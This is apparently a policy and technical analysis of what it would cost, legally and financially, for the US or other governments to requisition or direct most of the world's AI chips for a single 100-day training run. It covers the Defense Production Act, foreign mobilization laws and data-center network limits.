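Renting one million H100e for 100 days comes to 2.4 billion chip-hours, which would cost $6 billion at $2.50 per chip-hour. Prices from 2026 give a wider range.

| Price basis | Price per H100e-hour | One million H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 contract, March (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $5.6 billion |
| Completed H100 rentals, mid-October (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $6.6 billion |
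| Anthropic's original SpaceX deal, estimated | about $3.05 | $7.3 billion |
| Median advertised H100 price, mid-October (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $8.5 billion |
| Nebius on-demand H100 price from October 1 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $10.8 billion |

A large developer could pay any of these amounts. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. At $2.74 per H100e-hour, even renting all 16 million H100e in the reference case for 100 days would cost $105 billion.

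No one could rent 16 million H100e at that price, because people paid it for the few chips that were available. The installed stock is fixed over a few months, so every additional chip must come from someone who is using it or keeping it in reserve. The organizer can start with tenants who gain little from their chips and would leave for a small profit. After that it must outbid users with more valuable work, and eventually companies like Anthropic that earn several dollars for each dollar of serving compute. Owners will also demand a higher price if they learn that one buyer needs many chips by a certain date.

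How steeply the price rises depends on how readily other users give up chips. Suppose they give up about 5% of their chips for each 10% increase in price (an elasticity of −0.5). The organizer would then have to raise the price by about 14% to obtain one million of 16 million H100e, for a total bill of $7.5 billion. It would have to quadruple the price to obtain half of them, for about $210 billion. If users gave up only 2% for each 10% increase, the price would rise 38% for the first million and 32-fold for half the stock. These elasticities are illustrative, but SemiAnalysis described demand in early 2026 as relatively inelastic, which suggests the steeper case is more realistic. The calculation also assumes that tenants are free to sublet.

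Prices on China's grey market give some idea of what buyers will pay when they can't get chips any other way. A server with eight B300s sold there for about $3 million in late 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, which is 2.5 to 4 times the American price of $770,000 to $1.2 million. Those buyers paid that much for a few servers at a time, whereas a firm trying to rent half the world's chips would have to pay a similar markup on millions of them, even under the more favorable of the two assumptions.

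## What United States law lets the government take or direct

A firm that tried to rent half the world's AI chips would drive up the price. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where the government could instead order companies to serve it first. Congress wrote the relevant statutes for factories, mines and telephone lines, so it is often debatable how far they apply to data centers. Most let the government direct how a company uses its property. Only a few allow requisition, the compulsory taking of the use or ownership of private property, usually with compensation.

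### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute, is the government's main tool for directing industry. Title I lets the president require a company to fulfill contracts he considers necessary for national defense before all others. Willful refusal to put such a priority-rated order first can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

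In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the Act's workhorse and notes that agencies already use it to buy software and IT services. Computing time should therefore count as a service. The Act's definitions support this, since services include any effort needed for national defense programs, and facilities include buildings and services related to their use. The chips would count as materials, but an organizer who leaves them in place only needs to order their use. The government would also have to connect the run to national defense, which would be easy for a Pentagon project and harder for a run meant to improve one company's commercial model.

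Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out clusters, so they would struggle to reject an order for an ordinary lease on this ground. Meta could say it doesn't rent out the chips behind its recommender systems. Any provider could object to an order that required it to rewire a site or connect it to a competitor's site.

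A rated order can displace existing tenants because it takes priority over unrated and lower-rated contracts. In a factory, other customers may wait a few weeks. But a chip running a training job can't be used for other work, so a rated order for all of a provider's chips would shut out its ordinary customers for 100 days. Defense work that already had an equal or higher rating would keep its place.

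Section 707 of the Act shields owners from damages if complying with an order makes them break a contract. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned an award to an airline whose jets arrived late because the manufacturer gave military orders priority. A cloud company that promised Anthropic availability would have the same defense. It is less clear that Section 707 would stop Anthropic from canceling the contract.

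The government pays for what it orders, but a supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, so compelling suppliers could cost much less than bidding for their compute. At $2.74 per H100e-hour, 8 million H100e for 100 days would cost about $53 billion, a quarter of the $210 billion that a private buyer might have to pay. The payment goes to the owner, and a tenant that had been earning several dollars for each dollar it spent on compute gets none of it.

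Congress also has to provide the money. The stopgap funding law for late 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars the Defense Department from using its funds to start projects that had no funding the year before. Congress would probably have to vote separately to fund a consolidated run, even if the president had the authority to place the orders.

### Allocation and compelled contracts

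The government would need Title I's stronger powers to use chips that their owners don't rent out. Under Title I, the government can require a capable company to accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities to whatever extent the president considers necessary. Commerce Department rules provide for several kinds of allocation order, including set-asides, which require a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, and directives, which require it to take or stop a particular action. The government could use a set-aside to reserve every large cluster, or a directive to make Meta suspend some of its recommender work.

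The allocation power, read literally, would be enough for a consolidated run. But presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites. Baker also disputes some agencies' claim that they can force a company to accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make, since Congress never clearly gave them that power. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which judges distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous text, supports his position.

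Ordering computing time seems easier to defend than ordering a new product, because the owner would supply capacity it already has. But a judge who accepted an allocation of one-tenth of a cloud company's chips might not accept one large enough to shut down most commercial AI in the country.

The president may also have to make specific findings. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says he can't use Title I unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so a single rated order to one company would probably not require them, but allocating most of the country's chips probably would. With providers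 sold out for much of 2026, scarcity would have been easy to show.

### The Act's other titles

Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of goods needed for defense. It compels no one and mostly supports new capacity, so it is a poor fit for consolidation. The government can also use it to pay for equipment in privately owned plants, and that equipment might include better networks for chips already installed.

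Section 303, the part of Title III that covers purchases and subsidies, normally requires an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall. At $2.74 an hour, $50 million would rent a million H100e for about 18 hours. The president can waive some of Section 303's requirements. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), he did so when he declared petroleum production, refining and logistics essential to national defense. In April 2026 he also invoked Title III for natural gas infrastructure, including pipelines, storage and liquefied gas capacity. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. These determinations show how broadly presidents now define national defense, which supports his argument,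 but they only gave the government ways to spend money.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act would help before a run started. President Biden used its information-gathering power in an order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training runs. The order also covered the location and total computing power of large clusters, which an organizer would need to know. Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements among companies and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use such an agreement to pool their chips.

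Title II of the original Act would have suited a 100-day run well. It let the president requisition equipment or facilities, or only their use, for just compensation. He first had to determine that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had exhausted other ways of obtaining the property on fair terms. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953.

The lapse weakens the broadest readings of Title I. If allocating facilities had included taking them over, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate title with stricter conditions. The government could answer that when it allocates a facility, it leaves the owner in possession and only directs whom the owner serves. That argument would support exclusive use of a data center its owner still runs, but not sending in federal staff to run it.

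### When the Act expires

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of the stopgap funding law, which President Trump signed on September 2, moved the date to December 11, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

As of December 3, Congress had not passed another stopgap funding bill, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House had suggested one that could run through March 31. Congress would have to change the DPA's own expiry date again, as it did in September, because extending government funding would not by itself extend the Act. Without that change, the power behind an order for a 100-day run issued in early December would expire before the run ended. The liability shield in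 Section 707 and the provision for voluntary agreements are permanent.

The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. The House bill will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes it before January 3, 2027.

The bill would limit Title I's priority powers to declared natural disasters, public health emergencies and national emergencies declared by the president. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict their use. The limit would probably do little to stop a president who wanted a consolidated run, since he could declare the emergency himself.

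### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic if it didn't accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on what the government demands. If it wants Claude without the contractual restrictions, it can argue that this is the same product on different terms. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein considers the question open, but says the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favors the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and compelled training raises unsettled free speech questions.

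A demand for computing time would avoid much of this dispute. Cloud companies already sell it, and renting out chips doesn't obviously express a view. But a consolidated run also needs people who know how to train a very large model. Anthropic doesn't hire out its engineers to design someone else's frontier model, and it might object to the model's purpose. So the government would have a better legal claim to the chips than to the expertise, unless the developer was willing to help.

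The government might not need to win in court. Rozenshtein argues that a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior, partly because the law is uncertain. A cloud company might rather negotiate a well-paid lease than find out how far the allocation power extends.

### The order to Sable Offshore

On March 13, 2026, the Energy Department used the Defense Production Act to order Sable Offshore, a Texas oil company, to resume pumping oil through a California pipeline that had been shut since a spill in 2015 (Dodge and Tucker, 2026, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*). Ten days earlier, the Justice Department had concluded in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) that such an order has the force of federal law and may override state law. It also concluded that an order may displace penalties for violating a consent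 decree, which is a settlement that a court enforces.

Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* interprets the opinion as also applying to contracts that obstruct energy production. By the same reasoning, a DPA order might let a data center run generators beyond the limits in its state permits. However, the Energy Department also justified the Sable order by the need to maximize domestic energy supplies, which would be a much weaker argument for a training run.

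California sued, arguing that the Energy Department showed no emergency that justified the order (KCLU, *New legal challenges filed against Sable Offshore*, 2026). On August 19 a federal judge modified the consent decree, and Sable could continue pumping (Farah, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*, 2026). State officials can't use California's environmental law to shut the pipeline again, according to Bilyk (*CA can’t ‘veto’ Trump’s decision to order Santa Barbara oil pipeline restart*, 2026). By October the dispute was before a federal appeals court.

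Opponents of the order read the Act more narrowly in a press release, *Environmental Groups Oppose Trump Administration Order Facilitating Restart of Failed Oil Pipeline* (2026). They say that the order identified no existing contracts to prioritize, and that the Act doesn't let the government exempt a company from other laws. They also reject the government's claim that courts can't review the order, and warn that officials could use the same theory to help data centers. They accept, however, that the Act lets the government make businesses reprioritize contracts and move resources from their ordinary uses. Those powers cover most of what a consolidated run would require, so even if California wins, the government might keep most of its power to divert computing time.

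The case also shows that litigation can take longer than a training run. The August ruling came 159 days after the order, and the pipeline had been carrying oil since March. But Sable wanted to pump oil, while an unwilling cloud company would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A run that needed chips from many unwilling owners could lose some of those chips near the start.

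### Seizing a plant after its owner refuses an order

Two older statutes allow the government to take over plants, and they don't expire with the DPA. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy agency, if he determines that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security. The Energy Department is the atomic energy agency's successor. If a company refuses the order or fails to fill it in time, the president can take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency operate it. The government pays a fair rental while it holds the facility.

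Section 18 doesn't require a war, and a data center could plausibly count as a facility. The phrase "articles or materials" is the weak point in the government's case, because computing time is more naturally a service. The government could instead order a trained model and call that an article, but a cloud company could reply that it supplies machines and has never produced such a model. A court would also have to decide whether Congress had authorized the purchase exclusively for one of the eligible users, and a model also meant for civilian agencies would probably fail that test.

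The counterpart in Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, applies in time of war or when war is imminent. It lets the president order products that a company makes or could make. If the company refuses to give the order priority or to supply the goods at a reasonable price, the government can seize a plant equipped to manufacture arms or other necessary military supplies. In late 2026 the United States was fighting a war with Iran, which would help the government meet the wartime condition. A court might still ask whether the statute requires a formal declaration of war, and the word "manufacture" does not fit training a model well.

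Under both statutes, an owner can avoid seizure by filling the order. An organizer who wanted control of the data centers from the first day couldn't rely on either statute, because the owners might comply.

### Networks and foreign property

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president authorize government use or control of wire communication facilities, with just compensation, after he proclaims a war or threat of war. The definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services incidental to sending signals. It clearly covers fiber-optic lines, so the president could use this power to give a multi-site run priority on the links between campuses. Applying the definition to the chips would be difficult, since most of their work is calculation.

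The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to cut off a foreign tenant, freeing some chips for others, but blocking property doesn't give the government ownership of it. IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign parties that the president finds took part in or aided the hostilities. The government can't use it to take an American company's chips for an American training run.

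### What the government would have to pay

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation but doesn't authorize any agency to take property, so an agency needs a statute and money from Congress. The government can then file a declaration of taking, deposit its estimate of the price and receive title at once. That procedure is for land and buildings and would not clearly cover servers that an owner can unplug and remove.

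The Supreme Court set many of the rules for temporary takings after the Second World War. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for several years, and the Court held that the owner could recover the loss in value of its customer base as well as rent. A cloud company whose customers left during a 100-day seizure could make a similar claim. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat, the Court held that the government didn't have to pay for a price rise caused by its own wartime demand. On that principle, a government that took most of the country's chips could avoid paying for the price rise caused by the resulting shortage. At $2.74 per H100e-hour, using the 11.2 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2025 for 100 days would cost about $74 billion, before any claims for lost business.

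Tenants are in a weaker position than owners, and the Supreme Court reached different results in two cases about First World War orders. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for the year, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Court denied compensation because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had requisitioned a power company's electricity, and a paper mill lost water that it had a right to draw from the company's canal. The Court treated the mill's right as property and required compensation.

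A developer that leases a whole building might recover its losses, while a customer that buys computing time by the hour probably would not. Anthropic and OpenAI use chips that mostly belong to others, so billions of dollars could depend on how their contracts describe what they bought.

### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. No statute authorized the seizure. The government conceded that it hadn't met the conditions of Section 18 or of the DPA's Title II, which was still in force, and complained that Title II's procedure was too slow. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

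Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He considered presidential power strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's expressed or implied will. A president who seized data centers on his own authority would have a weak case, because Congress has let the general requisition power lapse and kept seizure statutes whose conditions he would be ignoring. His lawyers might argue that the lapse is only silence, but they would have a stronger case relying on the allocation power that Congress granted in Title I.

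Truman held the mills for 55 days before the Court ruled, although a district judge had ruled against him within three weeks. A government that seized data centers without a statute could likewise lose them halfway through a 100-day run. Its safest way to take over data centers before their owners had refused anything would be to ask Congress for a new requisition law.

| Demand | Best-supported power | Main conditions | Payment | Main weakness |
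|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority: a cloud company serves the government first | Priority-rated order, DPA Title I | A national defense purpose, and an Act still in force | Ordinary price, to the owner | The owner may reject work unlike what it sells |
| Exclusive use: owners stop other work and run their chips for the project | Allocation, DPA Title I | The same, and a finding of scarcity if the order controls the general market | Contract price to the owner, and perhaps compensation to tenants with property rights | Presidents have rarely used the power, and courts may reject it at this scale |
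| Seizure: the government takes over and operates the data centers | Military Selective Service Act, Section 18 | The owner refuses or fails to fill a qualifying defense order | Fair rental, to the owner | Computing time may not be an article or material |

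## Requisition powers in other countries and chips on foreign soil

Even the broadest reading of the Defense Production Act would clearly cover only chips inside the United States. Up to 30% of the world's AI compute, or 4.8 million of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, is elsewhere. China probably has the largest share of that, and its government has much wider powers over private property in a crisis than the US government does.

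### China's mobilization law

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, effective October 1. The adopted text, printed in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), lets the Standing Committee of the national legislature order full or partial mobilization when something threatens China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures while reporting to the Standing Committee.

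The reference to development interests makes the law easier to use for a training run, because China's leaders could argue that falling behind in AI threatens the country's development. An American president would have to connect the run to national defense. SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*, a report on the original 2010 law, quotes the other four grounds but not development interests. China's legislature probably wouldn't slow its leaders down much. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish state research institute, concludes that the revision in effect leaves the decision to the Communist Party and Xi Jinping. OSW also sees no evidence that Beijing made the changes to prepare a particular attack.

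The April draft of the revision, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), would let governments at county level and above requisition civilian resources once the state has decided to mobilize, if stockpiles can't meet the need in time. These resources include facilities, equipment and premises that an organization owns or uses, so the definition would cover rented chips as well as owned ones. The exemptions are mainly for homes, household necessities and welfare institutions. Datenna, a company that sells information on Chinese firms, describes the adopted rules in similar terms in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026).

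The draft also lets the government modify requisitioned property to meet military requirements, as long as it restores the property before returning it. This would help a consolidated run, because many sites would need better networks.

Owners would receive "fair, reasonable" compensation for property that is lost or beyond repair, and for direct economic losses. A cloud company probably couldn't claim for customers who left during the run, though an American owner might be able to. A company that refused could be fined and forced to comply. According to Adevărul's *China își pune economia pe picior de război* (2026), the adopted law also provides for detention and, in some cases, criminal liability.

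The adopted chapter covers both expropriation, which transfers ownership, and requisition, which is temporary (新华网's *全国人大常委会表决通过新修订的国防动员法* (2026)). The Institute for the Study of War, cited in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, thinks the addition of "expropriation" implies broader control over companies. But the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already provided for compensation for both, so the change may be smaller than it looks. A 100-day run would need only temporary use of the chips, which requisition covers.

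China's government could also leave the owners in charge and direct whom they serve. Under Article 49 of the adopted law, companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military production must put that work first after mobilization. Computing time isn't on the article's list, but the list is open-ended. If the army ordered a model from a developer, the developer's cloud provider would probably have to give that work priority.

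The law also makes surveys of mobilization resources part of the government's regular statistics, so officials can find out in peacetime what they could requisition. 佟 (2026), in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, reports that the revision adds a legal duty for those surveyed to supply the data. The data would help an organizer locate chips, although owners of smuggled chips have reason not to report them.

Foreign ownership would offer little protection inside China. RYT9's *จีนบังคับใช้กฎหมายระดมกำลังป้องกันประเทศฉบับใหม่*, relaying the news agency Kyodo, reports that the duty to obey mobilization orders is expected to extend to foreign companies operating there.

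### China's national computing network

China has been trying for several years to coordinate its data centers without declaring an emergency. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, begun in 2022, designated eight hub regions and ten data center clusters. The program aims to move computing work from crowded coastal cities to inland provinces with cheaper land and power. Planners have since expanded it into a national integrated computing network, meant to connect general-purpose data centers, AI clusters and supercomputers. The *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), China's current five-year plan, has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

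The network mainly matches each job to a suitable center. Customers can use it for storage and backup, graphics rendering, scientific computing and AI training. Centers can sell spare capacity to users elsewhere. Assigning separate jobs is much easier than making all the centers train one model together. The centers use different chips and software, including Nvidia's and Huawei's, which makes it hard to offer them as a single service.

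Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the newer centers were running at only about 20% to 30% of capacity, after local governments had backed more of them than customers wanted. These figures are the share of capacity in use, so they aren't comparable with the 30% utilization in the formula for training compute.

Requisitioning idle centers would cut off few customers. But fewer centers would have been idle if the state had been good at matching work to chips. By September 2026, customers in the Yangtze River Delta couldn't find H100 servers even at high rents, so any chips still idle were probably in the wrong place or of the wrong type. The program is therefore good evidence that Beijing can get data centers built and listed, but weak evidence that it could quickly combine them into one training run.

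### Britain

Britain's main emergency statute, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, applies to events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and to war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. In such an emergency, ministers can make regulations with the force of an act of Parliament, including regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The Act doesn't limit this to particular kinds of property, so it would cover chips and data centers.

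The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sets strict conditions for emergency regulations. They must be appropriate for dealing with some aspect or effect of the emergency, proportionate to it, and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects possessions, and courts normally expect compensation reasonably related to their value, so a seizure without payment would be vulnerable to legal challenge. A government would also have to explain how a model that takes 100 days to train would help with an urgent emergency.

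Emergency regulations lapse within 30 days, and much sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. Ministers can make new ones, but a 100-day run would need four sets in a row. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes these powers as a last resort, and the government didn't use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### France, Germany and the European Union

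| Law | Trigger | What it covers | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Defense Code, as amended in 2023 | A current or foreseeable threat to essential national activities, the population, territory or institutions, or one that calls for France to meet its defense commitments abroad | People, companies, goods and services needed to counter the threat | Material, direct and certain losses |
| Germany: Federal Requisitioning Act (*Bundesleistungsgesetz*) | A threat to the existence or democratic order of the federation or a state, or defense needs | Use or ownership of movable goods, use of buildings, and some services | Required; the constitution calls for a fair balance between public and private interests |
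| EU: Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | The member states' governments, acting in the Council, declare an internal market emergency | Priority requests for crisis-relevant goods, which companies can decline; semiconductors are excluded | The price in the accepted order |
| EU: Chips Act (2023) | The Council declares a semiconductor crisis | Priority orders to certain chip factories | A fair and reasonable price |

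The French law would be the easiest of these to use for a training run. It explicitly covers services, so the government could demand computing time without arguing about whether that is a material or an article. It also covers foreseeable threats, so the government wouldn't have to wait for a war. The cabinet can order a requisition by decree.

Germany could treat servers as movable goods and requisition their use. A separate economic security law lets it direct how companies make, allocate and use goods, but generally only after parliament has declared a state of tension or defense. Declaring a state of tension requires a two-thirds majority. Neither EU law would help much, because one excludes semiconductors and the other covers manufacturing new chips. An organizer in Europe would therefore have to go through national governments.

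Governments can prepare requisitions before they need them. In January 2026, Norway's military began sending about 13,500 notices telling owners that it might take their homes, vehicles, boats or machinery in a war (AFP, *Norway preparing for property requisitions in wartime*, 2026). Each notice is valid for a year and has no practical effect in peacetime. A government that sent similar notices to data center owners could check in advance which chips and networks would be useful.

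### American-owned data centers abroad

A data center in Abu Dhabi, Johor or Frankfurt is subject to local law even if an American company owns it. The host government can enter the building, cut the power or fiber connection, and give orders to local staff. Under international law, the United States generally can't do any of this there without the host's consent, but it can give orders to the American parent company. Ownership may also be divided. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building the Stargate UAE campus for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

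A host country that seized a data center would not necessarily get a working cluster. Russia placed the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management" in 2023 (Kwiatkowski, *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*). A brewery can keep producing beer under new managers, but a cloud data center often depends on login systems and scheduling software that the parent company runs from elsewhere. The parent could lock the new managers out. The host's engineers could erase the machines and install other software, much of which is freely available, but this would use up part of the time saved by not buying new chips.

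The US government could order an American cloud company to provide a certain number of chip-hours and let the company decide where to run the job. The company's engineers could start the job on its servers in Malaysia from the United States. It is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act allows this, because American courts presume that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless Congress says so. The government could argue that it was only ordering an American company to deliver a service in the United States.

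The host government could still stop the run. A 100-day job that displaced local customers would be hard to hide, and the government could order the subsidiary to restore their service or disconnect the site. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 also lets ministers forbid companies that do business in Britain from complying with some foreign trade measures.

France and the United States had a similar conflict in 1982. The Reagan administration had banned American companies' foreign subsidiaries from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Dresser, a Texas company, told its French subsidiary to stop work on compressors for the pipeline. The French government used its requisition powers to order the compressors delivered, and the subsidiary shipped them. Washington responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology, then lifted the pipeline sanctions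 that November. The case suggests that a determined host government can control what happens on its own territory, but that the company's home government may punish it afterwards.

### Export licences as leverage

The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to many countries, and often to resell or move them after they arrive. Licences can restrict who uses the chips and require security measures. The Commerce Department can revise, suspend or revoke a licence, and can block an operator from buying more American technology.

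These powers work better for denying chips to someone than for obtaining them for someone else. Operators in Southeast Asia that lost Chinese tenants under the US rental rule of November 2026 could choose their new tenants, so an organizer would still have had to offer them a contract. Washington could make priority access for an American project a condition of future licences, but applying that condition to chips already installed would be harder, because an owner who refused would still have the hardware.

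Withholding support would also work slowly. A supplier could stop providing repairs, replacement parts and software updates, but most installed chips would keep running through a 100-day period. The threat would matter more to an operator that planned to expand. A Gulf company waiting for a large shipment of new chips, for example, might lend its existing ones for three months to avoid losing the shipment. Any operator would need its own government's permission to agree.

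China could put similar pressure on its companies. It could tell a Chinese developer to use the servers it rents in Malaysia for a state project, but the server owner, the Malaysian government and American export rules could each hinder this.

### What each government could reach

The US government could try to obtain the 11.2 million H100e in the United States without asking any other government, subject to its own courts and Congress. China's government could probably reach somewhat fewer than the two to three million H100e that Chinese users have, because some are abroad. Running 2.7 million H100e for 100 days at the usual 30% utilization would give 7.0e27 FLOP, or 14 times the training compute of Grok 4. That is less than twice what Colossus 2 could do alone.

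The remaining roughly two to three million of the 16 million H100e are spread across Europe, the Gulf, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. American companies own many of them, but published counts don't show how many. The US government could probably start jobs on some of these chips through their owners, but it could rely on the chips for a whole run only if the host governments agreed. The Pentagon already has security-of-supply arrangements with some allies, under which each government helps the other get priority for defense orders. Most of these arrangements depend on companies cooperating voluntarily and would have to be extended to cover computing on this scale.

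Adding all the other chips outside China to the American fleet would increase it by only about 16% to 25%. The United States could therefore do without foreign consent if it had to. Any other government, including China's, would need American cooperation to get most of the world's chips.

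## Network limits inside one site

An organizer with the right to use a data center's chips still has to get them to train together, and a site built for other work may not have a network that can carry the traffic this creates.

### The three networks in a training cluster

The fastest network joins the chips in one scale-up domain, such as a server of eight chips or a rack of 72. Nvidia calls its version NVLink. The scale-out network joins these domains across the site through InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. A third network, often called the front end, connects the machines to storage and users.

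| Nvidia generation | Scale-up domain | Scale-up speed per chip | Scale-out speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 chips | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 72 chips | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin | 72 chips | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

These speeds are for each direction, while published NVLink figures, such as those in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, are twice as high because they are the sum of both directions. Network engineers usually count in bits, so 100 GB/s appears as 800 Gb/s. For the front end, NVIDIA provides 800 Gb/s for each tray of four Rubin chips, or 25 GB/s per chip. The scale-up links also have lower latency, at a few hundred nanoseconds instead of microseconds.

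Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside the scale-up domain when they fit, while pipeline and data parallelism can use the scale-out network. *NIXT* (2026), for example, describes training a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H100s. The run split each layer among the eight chips of a server and divided the layers into eight groups, each on a different server. One copy of the model therefore used 64 chips, and the cluster trained 32 copies in parallel.

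In *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) modelled how slower links would affect a 100-trillion-parameter model on 1.67 million Blackwell chips. With GB200-class links, chips would spend 5% of each step waiting for data, or 20% for a mixture-of-experts model. If the scale-up links were only as fast as the scale-out network, these shares would rise to more than 40% and 75%. Cutting the scale-out network to 100 Gb/s per chip instead would raise them to between 55% and 85%.

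Some models need less bandwidth than others. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) used communication recorded from jobs on up to 4,096 chips to estimate how long they would take at other network speeds. Llama 70B's running time depended heavily on bandwidth, but Grok-1 would have run almost equally fast over a wide range of network speeds. An organizer with slow networks could choose a model design that needs less bandwidth.

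### How switch ports limit a cluster

Suppose every switch has k ports and the network is non-blocking, meaning all chips can send at full speed at once. In a two-tier network, each bottom switch uses k/2 ports for chips and k/2 for links to the top switches. Each top switch can connect to k bottom switches, so the network connects k × k/2 = k²/2 chips.

With three tiers, the middle switches also need half their ports for links upward, so they can join only k/2 bottom switches into a pod. Each pod holds k/2 × k/2 = k²/4 chips. Each top switch can reach k pods, for a total of k³/4 chips.

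*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft got around this limit. The fastest Ethernet switches it considers handle 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 Gb/s. Two tiers of these switches would connect 2,048 chips and three would connect 65,536, so a non-blocking cluster of 100,000 chips would need a fourth. If the same switches instead provide 512 ports at 100 Gb/s, two tiers can connect 131,072 chips.

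The builders split each chip's 800 Gb/s connection into eight parts and attach each part to a separate network, called a plane, so that they can use the slower ports without losing bandwidth. This takes three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical components as a three-tier network of the same capacity. The chips must spread their traffic evenly over the planes, which older network protocols do badly. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, 2026) describes multi-plane designs as increasingly common in AI data centers.

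Three tiers of 512-port switches could connect about 33.6 million chips, so the port formula doesn't rule out a million-chip site. The equipment would be the harder part. Gherghescu and colleagues calculated that a conventional four-tier network for 800,000 chips would need 87,500 switches and 2.4 million cables between them, and that the cables and their optics would cost about $5 billion. Using four planes and giving each chip position in a rack its own network, or rail, could halve the cost of the switches and cut the cost of the links by two-thirds.

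Builders can also save money by oversubscribing the network, which means giving its upper tiers less capacity than the chips below could use. *Meta's H100 clusters* describes two clusters from Meta's Llama 3 period, each with 24,576 chips in non-blocking pods of 3,072. The network between pods was oversubscribed 7:1, so if every chip sent data outside its pod at once, each would get 57 Gb/s of its 400 Gb/s.

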